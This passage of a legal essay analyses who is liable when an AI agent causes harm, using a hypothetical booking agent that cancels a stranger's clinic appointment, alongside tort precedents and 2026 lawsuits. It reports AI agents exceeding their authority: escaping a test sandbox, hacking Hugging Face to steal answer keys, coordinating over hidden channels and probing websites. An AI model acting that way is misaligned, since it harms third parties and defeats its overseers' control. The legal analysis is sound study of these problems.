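The patient could also make an entrustment claim against the developer, for supplying a capable agent to a user who could not supervise it. The Restatement's comments extend section 390 to sellers, lenders and donors, so it doesn't matter whether the user paid. The word "chattel" is again a problem for software. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has more control than a car dealer because it can cut off a customer after the sale. The maker of an open-source framework usually can't cut off a user who has already downloaded it.

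The clinic user was arguably an unfit supervisor, because he couldn't read the agent's instructions to the booking system or tell whose appointment they concerned. But this is true of most consumers, and the developer knew nothing about him. Courts have disagreed about whether a manufacturer must know more than that to be liable. In *Moning v. Alfano*, which Engstrom and colleagues discuss, an eleven-year-old fired a slingshot pellet that blinded his playmate in one eye. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed a claim against the manufacturer and wholesaler, neither of which knew of the boy. New York's highest court rejected a similar claim against handgun manufacturers in *Hamilton v. Beretta*, though it said one might succeed if a manufacturer knew that its distributors were behaving unreasonably.

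Causation is also difficult to show. The recipient in a normal entrustment case misuses the thing, but here the agent itself misbehaved and the user failed to stop it. The patient would have to show that a more capable user would have prevented the cancellation. If the agent sent it without asking anyone, even an expert would not have prevented it. Her real complaint would then be that the developer built an unsafe agent, which she could bring directly as a claim for negligent design.

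Negligent entrustment suits cases where a developer was warned about a particular user. In April 2026, a woman filed *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) in a California court, and her first claim is negligent entrustment. She alleges that her former partner used ChatGPT to create false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). She also says that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings that he was dangerous, as eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* (2026) reports. If she can prove this, her evidence of what OpenAI knew would resemble the evidence against the salesman in *Vince*. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the entrustment claim, and the case concerns a chatbot that a person allegedly misused, not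 an agent that acted on its own.

A developer that had no such warning might respond as OpenAI did in a different suit. OpenAI told a Florida federal court that it could not have known what a man who carried out a mass shooting was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The developer in the clinic example could make the same argument about its user, but the argument would be harder to make about its own agent.

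Scholars writing about agents have mostly used doctrines other than negligent entrustment. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agent failures, points to product liability and to unjust enrichment, under which a company gives up profits it made unfairly at others' expense. It calls the lack of established doctrine for autonomous agents an open problem. *Acting with AI* (2026) sorts cases by how the user and the agent interacted. Where the agent drifted from the task by itself, the paper relies on strict product liability and also compares the agent to an employee who strays from his employer's business.

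### Keys left in vehicles

An owner who leaves the key in a parked car hasn't entrusted it to anyone. If a thief takes the car and injures someone, the victim has to argue instead that the owner was careless to leave the car so easy to take. American courts have disagreed about whether to accept that argument since at least the 1940s.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck in a public alley with the key in the switch. Within two hours, a stranger drove it away and ran over the plaintiff. A local ordinance required drivers to lock unattended vehicles, and the court read it as protecting people in the streets. Breaking it was therefore negligence, and the stranger's wrongdoing did not excuse the violation, because the ordinance existed to prevent such wrongdoing. The court also thought it fairer to place the loss on whoever created the risk than on an innocent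 victim.

In *Richards*, Mary Stanley left her car on a San Francisco street with the key in the lock, and a thief drove it into a motorcyclist. San Francisco had an ordinance against this too, but under its own terms it had no bearing on civil cases. The California court held that Stanley owed the motorcyclist no duty. She could have lent the car without being negligent, even though lending it would have made it more likely that someone would drive it than leaving the key in the lock did. She also had no reason to think that a thief would drive badly.

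A year later, the same court, the California Supreme Court, reached a different result in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955). Contractors had left two 26-ton bulldozers on top of a mesa over a weekend. Three young men who had been drinking came to race them. They couldn't start the one with a proper lock, so they took the other, found they couldn't stop it, and abandoned it as it headed for a canyon. It travelled about a mile, crossed a freeway and went through a house, seriously injuring the occupants.

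The jury had found for the contractors, but the trial judge ordered a new trial and the Supreme Court upheld the order. The contractors knew the machines attracted curious people, few of whom could operate one. A runaway bulldozer could do enormous damage, and a simple lock would have prevented it. The contractors argued that the young men's deliberate misconduct was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that frees an earlier careless party from liability. The court rejected this because such misconduct was one of the risks that made it careless to leave the bulldozer unlocked.

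The ordinance explains much but not all of the difference between *Ross* and *Richards*. In the D.C. Circuit's *Schaff v. R. W. Claxton, Inc.* (1944), the truck was in a restaurant's private parking space, where the ordinance didn't apply, and the court still left negligence to the jury. Distance can also defeat a claim. In *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company*, someone took a truck from a lot in Washington and crashed it many hours later in southern Virginia, and the victims lost despite *Ross*.

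California courts now look for "special circumstances", which include a greater foreseeable risk, a more serious potential injury or an easier precaution (*Archer v. Sybert*, 1985). One court found them where a business left a tow truck in a high-crime area with its key in the ignition (FindLaw, *Carrera v. Maurice J. Sopp & Son*, 2009). Another found none where a teenager stole keys from a body shop and crashed a rental car (Daily Journal, *Understanding the 'special circumstances' doctrine in stolen vehicle injury cases*, 2025).

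The clinic's booking system is more like the bulldozers than like Stanley's car. It checked some instructions but not cancellations, much as the contractors had properly locked one machine but not the other. The reasoning in *Richards* is also hard to apply here, because a car thief may drive safely, but using the missing check to cancel another patient's appointment harms that patient. The clinic could reply that a runaway bulldozer is an obvious danger to life and a cancelled appointment usually isn't.

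For the user, the closest comparison is leaving an agent logged in after it has finished its task. A stranger could then hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads (prompt injection), and the agent might follow them using the user's account. Under *Richards*, the user would probably owe the stranger's victim nothing unless there were special circumstances, such as an earlier attack on the same agent. *Ross* would help the victim most if a safety law required people to disconnect idle agents. Without such a law, she would have to persuade a jury, as in *Schaff*, that leaving the agent connected was careless.

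## Whether anyone answers for the agent as an employer would

Vicarious liability, unlike negligent entrustment, does not depend on what the user knew or should have known about the agent. An employer pays for an employee's careless driving even if it chose and trained him well. If the law treated a consumer agent like an employee, the clinic patient could recover without showing that the user ignored a warning or that the developer could have built a safer agent. She would still have to show that the agent's conduct was wrongful and that somebody counts as its employer, and neither is easy to show.

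Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, gives the usual reasons for making employers pay for harm their employees cause. Employers can bear or insure the cost more easily than their employees, and liability encourages them to choose, train and monitor employees carefully. The rule also protects victims when the employee has no money. That last reason always applies to an AI agent because it owns nothing.

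### The scope of employment

An employer is liable only for what an employee does within the scope of employment, also called the course of employment. The best-known exception comes from *Joel v. Morison*, an 1834 English case in which a servant's cart knocked down a pedestrian. The judge told the jury that a master is liable if his servant goes out of his way while on the master's business, but not if the servant is "going on a frolic of his own". American courts call the first kind of departure a detour.

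An employee who disobeys the employer isn't necessarily on a frolic. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses, but one driver obstructed a rival's bus anyway and damaged it. The company was liable because the driver was still competing for passengers on its behalf.

In the clinic example, the agent cancels the patient's appointment to free a slot for the user. A human assistant who did this would be much like the bus driver, and the employer would probably be liable even after telling the assistant to follow the clinic's rules. An assistant who cancelled an ex-wife's appointment out of spite would be on a frolic. Software has no private grudges or errands, so it isn't obvious what would count as a frolic by an AI agent.

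### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot.

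The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

However, the tribunal held Air Canada liable for its own negligence, not as the chatbot's employer. It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which is negligent misrepresentation, so it did not need to decide whether software can commit a wrong. The tribunal also didn't know what kind of chatbot this was, because the airline gave no evidence about it. The airline's argument would have been just as odd if a human clerk had given the wrong answer, since companies ordinarily answer for what their staff tell customers.

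The decision would help the patient if the clinic's own chatbot had cancelled her appointment. It helps less against the user and the agent developer, who had no dealings with her and told her nothing she relied on. She could cite it if either of them argued that the agent was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A California statute now bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence, but she would still need a claim against the user or the developer.

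### *Bird v DP*

The High Court of Australia's decision in *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024) makes it very unlikely that anyone in Australia would be liable for an AI agent as an employer is for an employee. A man sued the Catholic Diocese of Ballarat because an assistant parish priest had sexually abused him in 1971, when he was five. The priest was not an employee, although church rules gave the bishop at least as much control over him as an employer would have had. The Victorian courts held the diocese vicariously liable and awarded the man $230,000.

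The High Court reversed this. An Australian court must ask whether the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee, and then whether he committed the wrong in the course of that employment. The claim failed because the priest was not an employee.

The joint judgment also separated three kinds of liability that lawyers had been calling "vicarious":

- In agency, the law attributes a person's *acts* to a defendant who authorised them or adopted them afterwards.
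- Under a non-delegable duty, the defendant must ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care. If they don't, the defendant has breached its own duty.
- In true vicarious liability, the law attributes the wrongdoer's *liability* to the employer.

The court did not consider whether software could be an employee or an agent. The law firm Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, written in early 2026, concludes that AI agents are IT systems, not employees or legal agents. The firm knew of no Australian case on liability for them. It still advised organisations to assume they would be liable for what their agents do, since a claim could come under consumer law, contract, privacy law or ordinary negligence.

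Unlike Australia, Canada, New Zealand, England, Ireland and Singapore all accept vicarious liability for relationships "akin to employment", according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (2025). Giliker (2025), in *Caging the Bird*, calls this a "radical split" between Australia and other common law countries. Gomes and Mohseni (2025), in *Vicarious Liability and the Triumph of Form in Bird*, criticise the High Court for neglecting control and enterprise risk (the idea that a business should pay for the risks it creates) and want legislation to reverse the decision. One of the seven judges, Justice Gleeson, also thought the priest's relationship with the diocese was close enough to employment. But she would not have held the diocese liable, because he used his role as an opportunity for the abuse and did not commit it in the course of that role, according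 to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 326* (2024).

The patient may do better by relying on a non-delegable duty, and the High Court of Australia gave hospital and patient as an example of a relationship that creates one. The court has since widened this kind of liability in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), another case of abuse by a priest, where it held that a diocese had breached its own duty to the child. K&L Gates' *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026) explains that the duty can cover intentional wrongs by a delegate who is not an employee.

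If the clinic owes its patients a duty of this kind over their appointments, it can't escape that duty by saying it left the booking system to a software supplier. It is uncertain whether a duty about medical care extends to appointments. The duty also wouldn't make the clinic answer for the user's agent, because the clinic never delegated anything to the agent.

### The agent has committed no tort

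An employer pays for somebody else's tort, and an AI agent can't commit one because it is not a legal person. The agent therefore has no liability that a court could attribute to an employer, even in countries that take a broad view of employment.

Agency law has a similar problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes Simon Chesterman's objection that an agency relationship presumes "an underlying responsibility on the part of the AI system itself". *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* adds that both sides have to agree to the relationship, which current AI agents can't meaningfully do.

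One reply is to judge the agent's conduct as if a person had done it. A court would ask whether a human assistant with the same login and information would have been negligent, and if so, it would make the employer pay. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. The clinic example is an easy case for this test, because an assistant who deliberately cancelled a stranger's specialist appointment would be at least negligent. The test is harder to apply when an agent does something no human assistant could, such as sending hundreds of trial instructions to a booking system in a minute.

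Courts have some precedent for holding an employer liable when the victim can't sue the employee. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Company* (1928), New York's highest court let a woman sue her husband's employer after he negligently injured her while working, even though the law then barred her from suing him. But the husband had still acted wrongfully, and software can't commit a legal wrong, so a court would have to go further than *Schubert* to help the patient.

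A court could also attribute the agent's acts to the user, as *Bird* describes for agency, and treat him as if he had cancelled the appointment himself. The agent would not then need to be liable. But the user asked only for the earliest appointment and never authorised a cancellation. If he found out how the agent had got the slot and kept it anyway, the patient could argue that he had adopted the act. That argument would stretch existing law, under which the agent is expected to be a person.

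Australian cases on vehicles suggest that control would matter too. In *Soblusky v Egan*, the High Court held a man responsible for another person's driving because he had the right to direct and control it. In *Scott v Davis*, it refused to hold an aeroplane's owner responsible for a pilot who took the plane on a joyride, because the owner had kept no control over the flight. This approach could favour the less careful user, because a user who watches his agent and can stop it at any moment is more like the man in *Soblusky*, while one who goes off to cook dinner is more like the owner in *Scott*.

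### Choosing between two employers

A court that accepts one of these replies still has to decide who the employer is. The user sets the task and gets the appointment, but the developer shaped how the agent carries out tasks and can change that.

Courts have faced a similar choice with borrowed employees, whose regular employer lends or hires them out. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The House of Lords held that the harbour authority was still the employer, because the firm could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane.

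On this reasoning, the developer would usually count as the agent's employer. The user chose the appointment, but he didn't choose the instructions the agent sent to the booking system and probably couldn't have understood them.

The hire contract in *Mersey Docks* made the driver the hirer's employee, but that didn't decide the injured man's claim. A developer would therefore have trouble relying on terms of service that make the user responsible for everything the agent does, because the patient never agreed to them. Those terms might still let the developer recover money from the user.

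The comparison works less well when the user assembles the agent himself. Someone who connects a model to an open-source framework may decide which actions need his approval, and this gives him some control over how the agent works. If he runs a downloaded model on his own computer, its developer can't change or withdraw it, whereas the harbour authority could always recall its driver.

English courts no longer have to choose one employer to hold liable for the damage a worker causes. In *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawled through ducting in a factory and damaged the sprinkler system, which flooded the building. One firm had supplied him and another was helping to supervise his work. The Court of Appeal held both firms vicariously liable and divided the cost equally between them.

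Suppose a jury in the clinic example blames the platform for half of the $100,000 loss and the agent's conduct for the other half. The agent's employer would owe the $50,000 attributed to the agent. If the developer is the only employer, it owes the full amount. If the user is the only employer, he owes it but may be unable to pay. If both are employers, as in *Viasystems*, each bears $25,000, but the patient could collect the full $50,000 from the developer, which would then have to recover the user's share from him.

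In countries that accept relationships akin to employment, a court might compare the user and the developer using five features of employment that the UK Supreme Court listed in 2012 and that *Bird* quotes.

| Feature of employment | User | Agent developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can pay and is likely to have insurance | Often not | More likely, except for a small open-source project |
| The work is on this party's behalf | Yes | Only indirectly, through the fee it earns |
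| The work is part of this party's business | No, he is a private patient | Yes, if it sells a service that makes bookings |
| Created the risk by putting the agent to work | Yes, for this booking | Yes, for all its users |
| Has control | Over the task, and usually over when to stop | Over how the agent behaves |

The developer of a commercial agent fits most of these at least as well as the user does. The UK Supreme Court has since said that they matter mainly in doubtful cases, and that nobody is vicariously liable for a person who is clearly running an independent business. An AI agent has no business of its own, so a defendant could hardly use that exception. But all of these cases concerned people, and a court would still have to overcome the objection that the agent has committed no tort.

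### Four proposals applied to the clinic

Several scholars would reach the developer by other routes. They disagree mostly about the user.

Lior comes closest to ordinary employment law. She treats the AI as a subordinate and makes its principal liable for whatever it does. She argues that AI agents have no frolics (departures from the job for their own purposes) because people create them only to carry out tasks, so the principal is responsible even for a misaligned act. The principal is whoever can most affect the agent's actions through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in a technology's development this will often be the developer, but Lior expects operators and owners to become principals more often as use spreads. If there are several principals, they are jointly and severally liable.

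Under this rule, the patient could collect from the developer without proving that it was careless, and from the user too if he had enough control to count as a principal. The rule could be harsher on the user than employing a person would be. Suppose the agent had also searched the clinic's records and published another patient's diagnosis. If a human assistant had done this, the employer could argue that it was a frolic, outside the scope of the job, but Lior's rule has no such limit.

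Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* does allow for frolics. It sorts each harmful step by its connection to what the user asked for:

- **Pure tool use:** the user controls every step, and ordinary law on defective products and warnings applies.
- **Collaborative planning:** the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. (Where a person instead follows the AI's advice, the comparison is with professional malpractice.)
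- **Autonomous drift:** the agent pursues an aim that the user never gave it. This is the frolic, so the user is not liable and the developer faces strict product liability.

One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao classes this as collaborative planning rather than drift because the sponsorship, though unauthorised, was a means to the goal Heyneman had set.

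The clinic cancellation belongs in the same category, since it was an unauthorised means of getting the user his appointment. The user would therefore probably not be liable. The developer could be liable for letting the agent take an irreversible step that affected a stranger without asking for confirmation. If the agent had cancelled the appointment only to test whether it could, that would look more like drift. Yao would have courts use the agent's logs to tell the difference, and draw conclusions against a developer that failed to keep proper ones.

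The contractor comparison explains why the user might not pay, but not why the developer should. A human contractor is liable for his own torts, but here there is no human contractor. The developer's liability has to come from negligence or a defective design, so the patient again has to prove what vicarious liability would have spared her from proving. Kolt also quotes Matthew Oliver's objection that, under a control test, operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

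Kolt's own proposal avoids this by basing liability on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. A court would look at each party's access to information such as safety tests, its ability to alter the agent's design or operation, and its technical and financial resources. A large model developer scores highly on all of these and the clinic user scores poorly.

These criteria can point to different people. A volunteer who maintains an open-source framework might be able to add an approval step in an afternoon but be unable to pay $100,000. Kolt also considers only those who design, deploy and use agents, which leaves out the clinic's software supplier, who could have prevented this cancellation more cheaply than anyone. An Australian judge would probably leave a test like Kolt's to parliament, because the High Court in *Bird* refused to extend vicarious liability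 on the basis of "contestable policy choices".

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, begins by distinguishing victims who chose to rely on the AI, such as a client who replaced a lawyer with ChatGPT, from those who did not, such as a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car. Making the cyclist bear the loss would not improve safety, because the cyclist couldn't have known to take precautions against the system. Herbosch would therefore give victims like the cyclist a claim against both the developer and the deployer, meaning the person who puts the AI to use. Insurance schemes or public subsidies might cover part of the cost where the technology also benefits society.

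The patient is clearly an outsider. Herbosch favours strict liability for the developer but not the deployer, whose share would again depend on how well he understood the agent. The clinic user's share would therefore be small.

This proposal may be the most workable of the four for the clinic example, because it doesn't require a court to pretend that the agent is an employee or a contractor. But it describes what the law should be. It also brings back the question that decides most entrustment claims, because the patient would have to prove what the user knew to recover anything from the user.

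## OpenAI, Hugging Face and what a developer could foresee

Under existing law, the clinic patient will usually have to prove that the agent developer was careless or sold a defective product. Both claims depend heavily on what the developer knew, or should have known, about how its agents behave. The public had little evidence about this until summer 2026, when several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

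### What the models did

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI system that reached some internal datasets and credentials. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

To find out how capable the models were, OpenAI had asked them to solve hacking exercises without some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The models escaped a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions, and broke in to get them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a comparison of the break-in to going to the teacher's house to "steal the answer key".

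About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the court filing summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI has said that the incident didn't affect customer data, meaning the data of its own customers.

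Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and Meta said a "misconfiguration" had let a model reach the internet and hack another company (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Google made a similar disclosure.

A hacking test is very different from booking an appointment, but some later reports describe more similar cases. Kovacs's *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found OpenAI agents had probed websites for weaknesses during the routine job of fetching public data. At about the same time, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public government information. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) identifies the system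 it accessed as a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several more incidents. An OpenAI agent tried to hack a university's digital library, and Anthropic models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and got past a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. An October report described a model spending a stranger's test cryptocurrency, which developers use to try out software and normally has no market value.

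### What OpenAI knew before July

In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of the warnings it had received:

- **8 May:** An agent working on a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files, so it tried to break into an internal service to get them. The attempt failed.
- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet when it wasn't allowed to.
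- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents compromised part of Hugging Face's systems.

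OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood why the agents' messages to each other mattered. That is unlikely to help OpenAI much in court, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. California, however, alleges that OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

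The spreadsheet incident probably helps the patient most. Nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. OpenAI had accidentally given it a task that it couldn't finish by permitted means, and it tried a forbidden one. A user who asks for an early appointment at a fully booked clinic gives his agent a similar problem. The spreadsheet agent was still in training, though, so a finished product might behave better.

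### How often agents exceed their authority

The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs. If no run produced more than one, about 16% of runs had an unauthorised action, and sampling error alone means the true rate could be roughly 10% to 23%. This is good evidence that a developer should expect such behaviour sometimes, but it doesn't measure how often a consumer's booking goes wrong, which depends on the task, the agent's safeguards and the website.

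How often an agent harms another customer depends partly on the website. In Aikido's experiment with the imitation gym, the agent cancelled another customer's reservation in two of ten runs, but every run used a site with the flaw. If only one real booking site in 100 had the flaw, the same agent would cancel a stranger's booking in about two of every 1,000 tasks, and in fewer if most of the flawed sites had places free.

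The Hugging Face numbers are even harder to turn into a rate. According to the complaint summarised in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 of them (58%) joined the attack. But the agents shared messages and tools, so one agent's discovery could lead hundreds of others to do the same thing.

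### The lawsuits over the intrusion

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to. It sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over business practices that break other laws.

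To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST has to show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the intrusion. That may be enough, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the California Supreme Court accepted that a medical association could sue after it spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

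LASST is asking for an injunction that would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. It is also asking for its legal fees, but not for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The word "knowingly" is likely to be the main difficulty. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that made it. A negligence claim avoids this problem because the patient would have to show only that a reasonable developer would have taken more care.

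Two more suits followed in November, both in the same court. On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, also seeking an injunction. Four days later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance (interference with a right that the public shares). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

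California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them, and either could cost OpenAI far more.

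The court doesn't appear to have ruled on any of these suits by early December 2026. The Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that it is investigating several AI companies, a group of state attorneys general has questioned OpenAI, and Senator Josh Hawley has opened a congressional investigation. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

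None of the three suits is a damages claim by someone an agent harmed. Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but it hasn't sued. Its chief executive has made demands, which The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* puts at $100 million. The courts could therefore decide all three suits without addressing negligence, though the suits might still help the patient by revealing what developers knew.

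### OpenAI was also the user

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the agents, set their task, chose their safeguards and ran them on its own computers, so it can't blame a careless user. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. The clinic patient would have to find out from the clinic's records whose login cancelled her appointment, and then learn from that user which agent he had used.

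OpenAI had also asked its models to attack computer systems, although not Hugging Face's. Hacking during a hacking test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use than hacking during a task such as filling in a spreadsheet.

The intrusion would also be a poor basis for a product-liability claim, because OpenAI hadn't sold the model that did most of it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes that model as "released", but OpenAI says it was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. The developer in the clinic example supplied its agent to the public, so the patient has claims over the agent's release and design that Hugging Face would lack.

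### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The developer would probably argue that nobody could have predicted this particular cancellation. OpenAI has likewise called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

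A claimant doesn't have to show that the defendant could foresee the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because a child might well burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

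Much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker let a cover slip into a vat of very hot liquid. The heat caused a chemical reaction in the cover, and the liquid erupted and burned a man nearby. The employer could have foreseen a splash, which would also have burned him, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different risk, so he lost. American courts similarly ask whether the harm resulted from one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless.

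The patient would describe her harm as a loss to one customer caused by an agent doing something on a website that the website's owner never allowed. The developer would rather describe it as a worsened illness caused by an agent's use of a missing authorisation check. Foreseeability is fairly easy to show on the patient's description. Anthropic had noticed the general tendency before it released Opus 4.6, and by July OpenAI had written that it expected incidents like the Hugging Face one to become more common. A developer whose agent cancelled an appointment after that would find it hard to argue that it had no warning.

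It is harder to show that a developer could foresee the illness, because it might foresee lost bookings without thinking about anyone's health. But if the developer offers a general booking agent to the public, some users will book medical appointments, and a patient who loses one may have to wait for treatment. Once a court accepts that a developer could foresee this kind of injury, it doesn't matter that the patient's illness turned out to be unusually serious.

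Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to the owner of a tiger who left its cage unlocked. The comparison may be harsher than he intended, because American courts generally hold the keeper of a wild animal liable even if the cage had a good lock. With software, the patient would still have to show a fault in the developers' safeguards.

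### Negligent testing and release

She could argue that a reasonable developer would have tested the agent on imitation websites with common flaws before releasing it. Aikido's experiment suggests that this needn't take long. If the agent exploited a flaw in 20% of runs on such a site, ten runs would have about an 89% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Testing on well-built websites would be much less informative. If one ordinary booking in 10,000 goes wrong, the developer would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A developer could therefore run thousands of tests, honestly report no failures, and still have chosen its test websites carelessly.

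The patient would also have to show that better testing would have made a difference. Suppose the developer could have used the results to retrain the agent and cut the rate of cancellations from 20% to 5%. That would have prevented 75% of them, so hers probably wouldn't have happened, and she could recover full damages. If retraining could only have cut the rate to 12%, it would have prevented 40%, and she would lose unless the court adopted Herbosch's lost-chance rule.

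Hugging Face would probably have a stronger negligence claim against OpenAI if an engineer had misconfigured the test than if the models had escaped on their own. A misconfigured test is an ordinary mistake that a claimant can point to, while an escape that no reasonable precaution would have prevented might not be negligence. The Next Web suggests the opposite, that OpenAI would owe only an apology for a misconfigured test and much more for an escape. OpenAI's position is worse than either scenario suggests, because it resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its internal services.

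### A safer design

Claimants already sue AI developers for both negligence and product liability. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a suit over a death, the claimant alleges design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Florida's suit against OpenAI has two counts of negligence and two of product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

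To prove a design defect under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third), the patient would have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help a patient who can't examine how the agent works.

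In one safer design, the framework would fetch the list of the user's own bookings before sending a cancellation, and refuse to cancel anything that isn't on it. This check would have saved the patient's appointment whatever the model generated. It would be easy to build for one known booking system, but much harder for an agent that must work on any website, because the framework would have to recognise which instructions are cancellations and where each site keeps its list. A court would therefore be more likely to demand it of a specialist booking agent than of a general-purpose one.

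The developer could instead have a second AI model review each action before the framework carries it out. OpenAI uses automatic review in its products and concludes that its production guardrails would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, which is good evidence that this design is feasible. However, the Hugging Face activity involved hundreds of agents and stolen credentials, while the clinic's system received a single cancellation from a properly logged-in customer. A reviewing model might not have flagged that cancellation unless it also had information about whose appointment it was.

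The developer would reply that every additional check slows the agent or demands more of the user's attention. That is a reasonable argument against asking for approval at every click, but a weak one against checking cancellations, which are rare and sometimes irreversible.

### Failure to warn

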